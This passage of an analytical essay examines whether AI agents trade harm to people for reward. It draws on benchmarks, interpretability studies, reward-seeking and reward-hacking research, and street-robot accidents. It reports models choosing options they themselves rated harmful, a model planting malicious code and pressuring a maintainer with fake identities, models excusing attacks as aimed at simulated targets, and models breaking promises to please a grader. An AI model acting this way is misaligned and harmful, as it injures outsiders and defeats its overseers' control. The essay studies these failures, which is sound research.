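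Müller and Cannon's objection does not apply to the delivery robot, which has only instrumental intelligence, though they accept that such machines can do serious damage if people design or use them badly. Whether reflection changes a more general agent's goals depends on the standard it uses to judge them. A robot that judges its goals by its present reward will find that adopting a concern for pedestrians would lose it 8 points every time somebody was in the way, so it will keep the goal it has. For the objection to hold, the agent must judge its goals by some other standard and act on the result.

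Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine would have to learn any complex goal, because designers can't write one down in full, and that learning it would require the machine to reason about what its own goals are. He thinks such a machine would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so this reasoning could lead it to take other people's goals into account. The argument requires a goal that is complex and partly unsettled, whereas the delivery robot's goal is simple and exactly specified by its reward. It also requires the machine to treat the absence of a sharp line as a reason to include other people. A machine could recognise that its own interests differ from other people's only by degree and still give very little weight to those furthest from its own.

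Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible and includes no estimate of how likely it is. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them to act, so they might learn some concern for people along with the moral rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Rating a harm and choosing it

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the position of a manager with a target to meet. In the first set of scenarios, one option meets the target but hurts some people, and the other spares them but misses the target. In one example, improving a farm's crop yield causes small injuries to the workers. Three language models wrote the scenarios, which add pressure to accept the harm: it is statistically small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and failure may get the system switched off. In a second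 set of scenarios, the only damage is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should accept it and meet the target.

The main test has 1,428 choices involving people and 1,012 involving only objects. Simhi and colleagues also had people and models rate which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 means the option achieving the goal is much worse and 4 means neither is.

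| Rater or model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at stake | Average harm rating, scenarios with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | not tested | 2.14 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1.07 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1.46 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 1.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 2.99 |

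Every model recognised the harm and, like people, rated the scenarios with objects close to neutral. But a model's ratings did not predict its choices. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, rated the harmful options about as badly as the scale allows but avoided them only 7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them the mildest rating and nearly always avoided them. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the harm but give too little priority to avoiding it.

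Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% for avoiding harm to people, but much of its caution was evidently not about people. It chose the damaging option in at most 4% of the scenarios with people and only 13% of those with objects, where it usually missed its target to protect the furniture. A model can get a high score for avoiding harm just by choosing whichever option sounds safe. GPT-4o chose the damaging option in 97% of the scenarios with objects and at most 56% of those with people. It hurt people much more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but having human victims changed its choices far more often.

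The choices were also easy to shift. Simhi and colleagues added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", which gave the models no reason to think the harm was smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm avoidance then fell from 56% to less than 1%, GPT-5's from 87% to 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 96% to 90%.

The choices in this experiment are hypothetical. The model must pick one of two options, can't propose a third, and fails the item if it refuses to choose. A real manager would often look for a way to protect the workers and most of the crop. Some models' answers mentioned that the situation might be a test. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that a model can rate a harm as serious and still choose the option that causes it.

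### Changing the judgement without changing the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for this separation inside three open models. They gave each model a simulated office with a task, some facts and a set of software tools. In the key cases, the model could take an action that a stated policy forbade, for instance because someone had not given consent. The researchers asked the model to label the action ALLOW or BLOCK in one version of each case, and to choose what to do next in the other.

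The models often gave the right label and preferred the forbidden action anyway. This happened in 16 of 60 test cases for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral Small 3.2 and all 60 for Gemma3-27B.

One explanation is that information about the policy is lost when the model turns from judging to acting. Chen and colleagues tested this using the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier to tell forbidden cases from permitted ones using the numbers from the judging task, then applied it unchanged to those from the acting task. At the best layer in each model, the classifier would rank a forbidden case and a permitted one correctly 88% of the time for Qwen, 84% for Gemma and 76% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some of the information separating forbidden from permitted cases was still present when the model chose what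 to do.

The researchers then found a small change to the model's internal numbers that shifts its judgement towards BLOCK, and made that change while the model was choosing an action. For comparison, they made an equally large change derived from the action choice itself. The change derived from the judgement had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the model's preference for the forbidden action, and in Gemma it slightly increased that preference instead of reducing it.

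That comparison is a little unfair, because a change designed to alter the choice of action will do so better than one designed for something else. In a further test that avoids this problem, the model judged the action and then chose what to do within a single text, with the written verdict fixed at BLOCK. Strengthening the internal judgement just before the verdict had no more detectable effect on the later choice than a random change of the same size.

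When the prompt contained the written verdict BLOCK instead of ALLOW, all three models moved strongly away from the forbidden action. In Qwen and Mistral, this change shifted the preference about twenty times as far as the internal push did. The models seem to have treated the written verdict as new information to act on, but made little use of the internal state that would have produced the same verdict.

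Experiments on three mid-sized models show that a system can recognise a forbidden action without that recognition controlling what it does. The models come from three different developers, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training, but it may not hold in much larger models or in ones that reason at length before acting. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred one tool call to another, not how often they carried out a forbidden action, and each intervention altered the numbers at only one point in the text. The policies were office rules written in the model's prompt, and an internalist can fairly say that labelling a file transfer BLOCK is not a sincere moral judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't refute internalism, but it does count against the engineering assumption that a model will automatically cause less harm as it gets better at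 recognising harm.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The written verdict's effect suggests that models which reason in words before they act might do better, but an incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to get malicious code into a real public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked separately,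 that continuing would harm a real person. But it attacked just as often, and with all 16 additions it continued in every run. In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, another later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in none, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%. However, the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement, or of GPT-6 Astra's misconduct, would carry over to real work.

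### Missing aversion or outranked aversion

Models that injure people despite knowing that harm is wrong might still have some aversion to harm that ranks below finishing the task. For example, a delivery robot that loses 5 points of reward for an injury might go round a pedestrian if the detour takes three seconds longer, but drive into them if it takes eight. Someone who saw only the eight-second case would think the robot was indifferent. Varying the length of the detour would show whether it was, because an indifferent robot would drive into the pedestrian to save even one second.

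Simhi and colleagues found that every model avoided harm more often when the harmful option affected 15% of people than when it affected 5%. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were also more willing to cause harm for a 50% benefit than for a 10% one. A system indifferent to harm would have responded to the benefit but not to the number of victims. So these models did count harm against an option, though Qwen-3-8B plainly gave it very little weight.

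A negative weight could still reflect an instrumental aversion. Simhi and colleagues report that some answers showed what they call a "fear of exposure", and a harm that affects more people is harder to hide. To separate that motive from a final aversion to hurting people, the experiment would need scenarios in which nobody could ever discover the harm.

Mythos 5's reasoning is harder to interpret. It often claimed that the people it was targeting were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that it and other models gave for this. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have left the same file. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that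 the maintainer was real. They describe this pattern as a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task.

On the priority reading, these excuses could be evidence of aversion. People make excuses when they want to do something they would otherwise object to, and an indifferent agent would have nothing to excuse. But language models are also trained on millions of human excuses, and training may have favoured reasoning that sounds acceptable, whether or not the model had any aversion. Many of the replays contained no excuse at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm.

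When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped short of an attack in the wider test, their stated reasons were mostly that it would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. If those reasons are accurate, Opus 5 had an aversion to attacking that usually stopped it, while Mythos 5 had at most a weak one and might have attacked more often had it been easier. In its own investigation of other incidents, Anthropic distinguished two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning about whether the model was operating on the real internet, and the other was recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

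A direct order had more effect on Mythos 5 than evidence of harm did. The model attacked in every run when its notes said only that the maintainer was real, but in 3 of 25 runs when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack. The original exercise contained no such order, and AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one. That is close to the assumption that an agent able to recognise harm will avoid it.

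Written instructions can also weaken a model's harm avoidance. Two short sentences reduced Gemini's to almost nothing, so a designer who relies on instructions depends on whoever writes the prompt. Increasing the weight the model gives to harm itself would be more dependable. If the priority reading is correct, the model already has an aversion to harm, and strengthening it should be easier than creating one. The difficulty is strengthening the aversion to harming people without also strengthening the aversion to damaging objects. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people in 96% of its choices, but a delivery robot that was equally careful with objects such as furniture would stop for every empty box on the pavement.

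## How far real systems fit the description of a reward maximiser

A designer can try to make a machine more averse to hurting people by changing the reward used to train it. Whether this works depends on how reward affects the system. Premise 1 assumes that the trained agent ranks its policies by expected return. Some machines do, but many reward-trained systems may not, and the machines now on the streets fit this description even less well.

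### Optimal, reward-trained and reward-seeking

An *optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected return under a given reward function. It is a mathematical object, so it exists whether or not anyone builds a machine that follows it. In the delivery example without a penalty, the optimal policy is to drive through the pedestrian.

A *reward-trained* system is one whose behaviour was shaped by reward. It may fall well short of the optimal policy, and it may never receive a reward again once training ends. A *reward-seeking* system pursues reward as a goal, so its choices change with its beliefs about what brings reward.

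The bumper switch from an earlier section illustrates the difference between a robot that seeks reward and one that was only trained with it. A robot that seeks reward will unplug the switch once it learns what the switch does, and will then drive through the pedestrian. A robot that was only trained with reward may have no tendency to unplug the switch if it never touched it in training.

If the reward leaves out injury, the robot endangers the pedestrian whether or not anything inside it represents the reward. If training has strengthened driving straight ahead, the robot drives straight ahead. So the argument still works with a weaker first premise, that training has produced the behaviour the reward ranks highest. But this premise is plausible only for situations like those in training. In other situations, the robot's behaviour depends on exactly what training strengthened.

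### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not try to obtain reward. On his account, reward changes the agent, because after each reward the learning algorithm makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations just before each press are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. Computations about the button rarely come before a press. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no motive to seize the button, because nothing in its training has made pressing it attractive.

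In reply to the objection that some learning methods provably converge on the optimal policy, Turner argues that the proofs assume an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a training maze, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but hardly anyone makes that their main aim.

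Critics reply that the argument covers fewer systems than readers tend to think. Turner limited it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. An agent designed to plan by searching for the highest reward does optimise reward. The critics add that even a simple training method could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward, so the choice of method doesn't determine whether a system optimises reward.

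Turner has since conceded that language models differ from the rubbish robot in an important way, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that are already available to the model. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over a finished task.

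How well the delivery robot fits the description depends on how it works. A planner that has the reward function fits premise 1 exactly. The Q-learning robot fits it less well, since its stored estimates may be out of date, as they were after its designer removed the penalty. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not contain an estimate of return.

### Tests on language models

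A model that seeks reward and a model that pursues its designers' goals will behave identically as long as the reward matches those goals. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve a description of the grader's preferences in the prompt, or suspect a test.

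Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task it could complete only with that tool. The models were snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The table gives the share of runs in which a model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
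| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference would be about zero if a model ignored both authorities, and negative if it sided with OpenAI's leadership. The late snapshot sided heavily with the grader. It had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed its behaviour little.

The same tendency grew in coding tests where the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than graders, the models' leanings changed comparatively little during training. More training had therefore made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

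These snapshots came from a capabilities training run that included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Turner's prediction concerns a stricter kind of reward-seeker, which would give up the task and interfere with the reward signal, so the o3 result doesn't refute it. The result does show that a model came to fit premise 1 more closely as its training went on.

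*Reward hacking* means scoring highly in a way the designers didn't intend, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern AI agents often cheat like this, sometimes despite instructions not to. But a model can cheat without seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip. It may do so from habit, without reasoning about how its work will be scored.

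Still, hacking and following the grader's supposed preferences tend to go together. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack, the effect of the grader's supposed preference on the model's coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5, which Redwood trained the same way, changed far less.

Models that learn to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in unrelated settings. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 for models trained on its own coding environments, in a study summarised in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut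 is acceptable, so that it has less reason to learn that it is defying its designers.

In 2026, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that the company knew were open to cheating, to imitate a training run without its usual precautions. In simulated hacking exercises, including one based on the AI Security Institute's incident, the model attacked outside organisations' computers even after describing them as real. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not raise its score. It is the closest of these systems to the robot in the thought experiment, because it harmed others when that helped its score and otherwise mostly left them alone. However, the attacks were simulated, and Anthropic had deliberately left the opportunities to cheat in place.

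### Aversions that training leaves alone or fails to extend

If a reward-trained system isn't a perfect maximiser, that can make it safer than its reward. Suppose a designer first trains the delivery robot to imitate careful human couriers, then rewards it for speed without penalising injury. Let π be the probability that it drives through a pedestrian, and let θ be the logarithm of the odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). A simple *policy-gradient* method adjusts θ directly, and on average each trip changes it by

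$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \times 8 \times \pi(1-\pi)$$

The 8 is the difference in return between the two ways. With the learning rate α at 0.1, a robot that starts with a one in ten chance of driving through reaches even odds after about 17 trips. If it starts at one in a million, reaching even odds takes about 1.25 million trips, because the reward can strengthen an action only when the robot tries it. If the designer stopped training this second robot after 100,000 trips, it would almost never hit anyone, even though hitting people earned the higher return.

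That robot's aversion would come from the couriers it imitated, and training on the reward had not yet removed it. A similar aversion may protect people from language models, which learn from human writing before anyone rewards them. But a neural network could lose the aversion faster than in this calculation, because what it learns in one situation also affects how it acts in others. If the robot learns to pass close to bollards, it may start passing close to people too.

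Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by teaching an aversion that doesn't extend to new situations. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, even though its reward was correct in training. Højmark and colleagues describe the standard example, in which an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learns to run to the right instead of learning to seek the coin.

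Suppose the designer penalises injury by 1,000 points, but every pedestrian in the simulator is standing or walking. The rules "go round people" and "go round tall things" then earn the same return on every training run, so training on that reward can't separate them. A robot that has learned the second rule meets someone who has fallen on the pavement. It detects an obstacle and correctly judges that its wheels can clear it. It then drives over the person's legs to save eight seconds, although the reward function would have scored this at −952.

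The designer would have had to add people lying down to the simulator, along with wheelchair users, crawling toddlers and anyone else whose shape breaks the rule. A better camera, a larger penalty or more practice with the same upright pedestrians wouldn't have helped. Adding such cases helps less with a reward-seeking robot. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on the added cases too, so training creates no pressure for its goal to change.

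### The MACHIAVELLI games

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games for measuring how often agents harm others in pursuit of points. The games, written by professionals and published by Choice of Games, contain more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list.

The labels on each action cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including killing, physical harm, deception and theft. They also record how much money, influence or other power the action brings, and whether it makes other characters worse off. An agent's violation score is its total over a whole game, scaled so that a player who chooses at random scores 100.

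*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on ten of the games. The reward-trained agent used Q-learning with a neural network and practised on each game for 50,000 steps. A second version had an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimated value of any action that a separate classifier labels harmful. The language-model agents used Llama 2, a small open model, with and without an added request to behave ethically.

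| Agent | Points, as % of those available | All violations | Killing | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 180 |
| Reward-trained, with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 113 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 101 |
| Llama 2, asked to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 95 |

If harm never helped in the games, an agent indifferent to it should have hurt people about as often as random play did. The reward-trained agent hurt people much more often, which suggests that the games frequently reward harm. Part of the gap may arise because the scores are totals, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit violations.

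The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level and lowered the agent's score by 2 percentage points of the total available. So in these games the agent could replace most of its harmful choices with others that scored nearly as well. A penalty is most useful in such cases because even a modest one changes the agent's choice.

Llama 2's lower violation scores are weak evidence of good character, since it barely beat random play on points. They are also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. The reward-trained agents played the same games they had trained on, so their scores show how training on reward makes agents behave in familiar situations, but not how they would behave in new ones.

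Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and blends its action probabilities with those from classifiers that recognise harmful choices. When the two were weighted equally, total violations fell to the level of an agent acting at random, but points fell by nearly half, to 15.6%. They also ran the method in reverse on the agents trained with a conscience penalty, and killing and deception rose almost to the levels of the agents trained without one. Whoever controls the blend can therefore undo most of the penalty's effect without retraining the agent.

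Overman and Bayati tested their overseer method on one of the games, *Pendragon Rising*. Five copies of a language model checked for different problems, such as physical harm and broken promises. Violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. A model from the same family as the overseers judged what counted as a violation, so it may have missed the same ones they did.

### How street machines divide the work

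Companies that run driverless cars and delivery robots publish few details of their current software, but in the traditional design, neural networks find and classify objects, such as people and vehicles, in data from cameras and other sensors. Another component predicts where each object will go. A planner then compares possible paths, and a controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Many vehicles also have a separate emergency system that brakes if something gets too close. Some newer cars use one large network for much of this process. Delivery robots use a similar design at walking speed, and remote staff can often take over when a robot gets stuck.

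In the traditional design, the planner is the part that best fits premise 1, though it may not have learned anything. It often gives each path penalties for time, discomfort and closeness to obstacles, then picks the path with the lowest total, which has the same structure as maximising reward. But engineers usually forbid paths that run into a detected person, or give those paths a penalty far larger than any saving in time. Premise 2 or premise 3 then fails when a pedestrian is in full view.

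The networks that recognise objects learn from labelled examples and are scored on accuracy, not on how soon the vehicle arrives. Few machines on public roads therefore match the thought experiment, which requires a single learner that controls the vehicle, is rewarded for speed and has no effective safeguard for people. The lenient driving rewards discussed earlier came mostly from research in simulators. A pedestrian is more likely to be in danger when one part of the system passes incorrect information to the next, because the planner can leave room only for people the system has detected.

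### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes the car as a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk (KPBS, 2019).

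According to the board's findings, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it kept losing the record of movement that would have shown she was heading into the car's lane.

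About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object. Moments later, it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had switched off emergency braking and emergency steering because both were known to behave erratically, so the car slowed only gradually. It was still travelling at 40 miles per hour with 1.2 seconds left, and the system alerted the human operator about a second later.

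At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop within roughly 23 metres if it brakes hard on a dry road. Even full braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, had it taken effect at once, would have cut the impact speed to about 10 miles per hour. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the board its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the crash.

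The company was relying on the operator to stop the car in an emergency, which the emergency brakes no longer did, but she was looking at her phone. Fortune reports that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

People made these trade-offs, and the facts don't point to a learner that sought reward or gained by hitting someone. An emergency brake that stops the car for every shadow is unpleasant and can cause crashes behind it, so engineers have to decide how likely a collision must be before the brake acts. Switching the brake off means it won't act however likely a collision is. That decision might have been defensible if Uber had replaced the brake with something equally reliable, but it relied on one person who had little to do for most of the trip.

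### Injuries from delivery robots and driverless cars

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot from Starship Technologies drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*), and Wilkins (2026) also puts the number at nine in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Starship said the robot had misread the signal, and blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up.

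If Starship is right, the robot made an error rather than trading anyone's safety for time. A penalty for hitting pedestrians would not have applied to the injuries, because the robot never touched the people who were hurt.

*Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026), an NBC News report, describes a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her to the ground. She is apparently the Arizona State University employee whose case the AI Incident Database lists. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) adds that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and a robot company over an alleged collision. These reports show that pavement robots are involved in injuries, but we can't tell how common such injuries are without knowing how far the robots travelled.

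Driverless cars have a much better record to examine. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo's reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
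| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the roughly 93 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Both totals include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and it depends on several adjustments. Waymo takes human crash rates from police records, leaves out freeways and reweights the rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the gap between Waymo and human drivers would remain. The figures exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits somebody else. Quartz (2026) reports that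 analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using data from about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The figures cover crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

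In San Francisco, the institute found a reduction of only 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Both figures could be right, because the institute counted minor crashes as well as injuries and covered earlier years. Both figures indicate that the cars crash less than people do, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on which crashes one counts.

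### Where a deployed machine might trade safety for time

A good safety record doesn't show whether a machine is prohibited from injuring people or just assigns injury a very large penalty. Both lead to the same behaviour unless hitting someone would save an enormous amount of time, and nobody can arrange that test on a real street.

The thought experiment is more useful for predicting smaller decisions. Even a robot that never drives into a detected person has to pass people at some distance and speed, and it needs a threshold for how sure it must be that something is a person before it stops. More caution takes more time in each case. If engineers or a training process adjust these settings only to reduce delays, the robot will pass people faster and closer, and stop for fewer obstacles that might be people, until the added risk causes as much delay as the new settings save.

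A company could test for this in a simulator by tightening the delivery deadline and measuring how much room the robot leaves pedestrians. If it leaves less room as the deadline tightens, it is trading their safety for time, even if it has never hit anyone. The test would not detect the danger in Tallinn, where a robot with plenty of time could have misread the light just as easily.

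## Rules that cannot be traded against time

A robot would pass that simulator test if it kept the same distance from pedestrians however tight its deadline became. To build such a robot, a designer has to prevent it from accepting a higher risk of injury to save time. Several designs attempt this, and some prevent the trade more fully than others.

### A budget for harm

The standard design is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more costs kept separate from the reward. The designer sets a limit d for each cost, and the agent looks for the highest expected return among the policies that stay within the limits. With injury as the only cost, the problem is

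$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid \pi] \le d$$

where G is the return and H is 1 if the robot injures someone on a trip and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot can squeeze past the pedestrian for a return of 48, with a 1% chance of injuring them, or go round for a return of 40 with no risk. The reward has no term for injury, and the harm budget d is 0.1%. If the robot squeezes past on a share x of its trips, its expected return is 40 + 8x and its expected harm is 0.01x. The harm stays within the budget if x is at most 0.1. Since the return rises with x, the best policy is to squeeze past on one trip in ten, picked at random. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 1999 result by the mathematician Eitan Altman that the best policy in such problems may have to randomise.

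Many algorithms solve the problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. They charge λ points for each unit of harm above the budget and maximise

$$40 + 8x - \lambda\,(0.01x - 0.001)$$

Squeezing past more often adds 8 points per trip and subtracts 0.01λ, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which Kushwaha and colleagues call the "price" of violating the constraint. The gain and the loss are equal when λ is 800. The solver has therefore set a harm penalty of 800 points, for which the break-even probability is exactly 1%.

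The designer doesn't have to know the right λ in advance. The algorithm raises λ when harm exceeds the budget and lowers it when harm is below the budget. Say λ starts at 0 and changes after each round of training by 10,000 times the difference between harm and budget. At first the robot always squeezes past, so λ rises by 90 a round and reaches 810 after nine rounds. The robot now always goes round, and λ drops by 10 to 800, where the two routes score equally. If the robot settles ties in favour of speed, it squeezes past again, and λ jumps to 890 and takes nine more rounds to return to 800. The robot therefore squeezes past in one round out of ten, which is what the budget allows. But within any single round it either always squeezes past or never does, so a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would release a robot that always squeezes past.

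A budget does limit how much harm a robot will do to save time. If the detour took 80 extra seconds instead of eight, a robot with a fixed penalty of 801 points would switch from never squeezing past to always doing it. A robot with the budget would still squeeze past on one trip in ten, and λ would rise to 8,000. However, the robot uses its allowance of harm wherever that saves the most time, and the pedestrian on each of those trips faces the full 1% risk. If the only fast way is straight into the pedestrian, the best policy takes it on one trip in a thousand, so the budget does not forbid running people over.

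### A robot trained on a budget

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulated homes, the robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. It incurred a cost for each unsafe event, such as hitting an obstacle it had seen but could no longer see, knocking over fragile things near its target, or touching a lit stove. The table compares it with a robot trained only to complete the tasks, using reinforcement learning.

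| Task | Success, task reward only | Success, with budget | Unsafe cost per run, task reward only | Unsafe cost per run, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The limit reduced measured unsafe behaviour by about 84%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, but every one strict enough to meet the same limit gave a lower success rate than the adjustable multiplier.

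They set each budget at 20% of the cost that the task-only robot had settled into. This spares the designer from inventing an absolute number, but it also means that a more careless predecessor earns its successor a larger allowance. A cost of eight per fetching run is still a lot for a home with a toddler in it. (The cost counts damage to objects, so it isn't a measure of injuries.)

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training of this kind treats safety as a soft objective. Once the robot is at work, its behaviour depends on the network's output, and nothing forces its next movement to stay within the limit.

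### Safety filters

A stricter constraint applies at every moment instead of on average. For example, a car must always keep a minimum distance from other road users, and a robot arm must never exceed the force its motors can bear. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits are hard to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with a safety filter between the policy and the motors.

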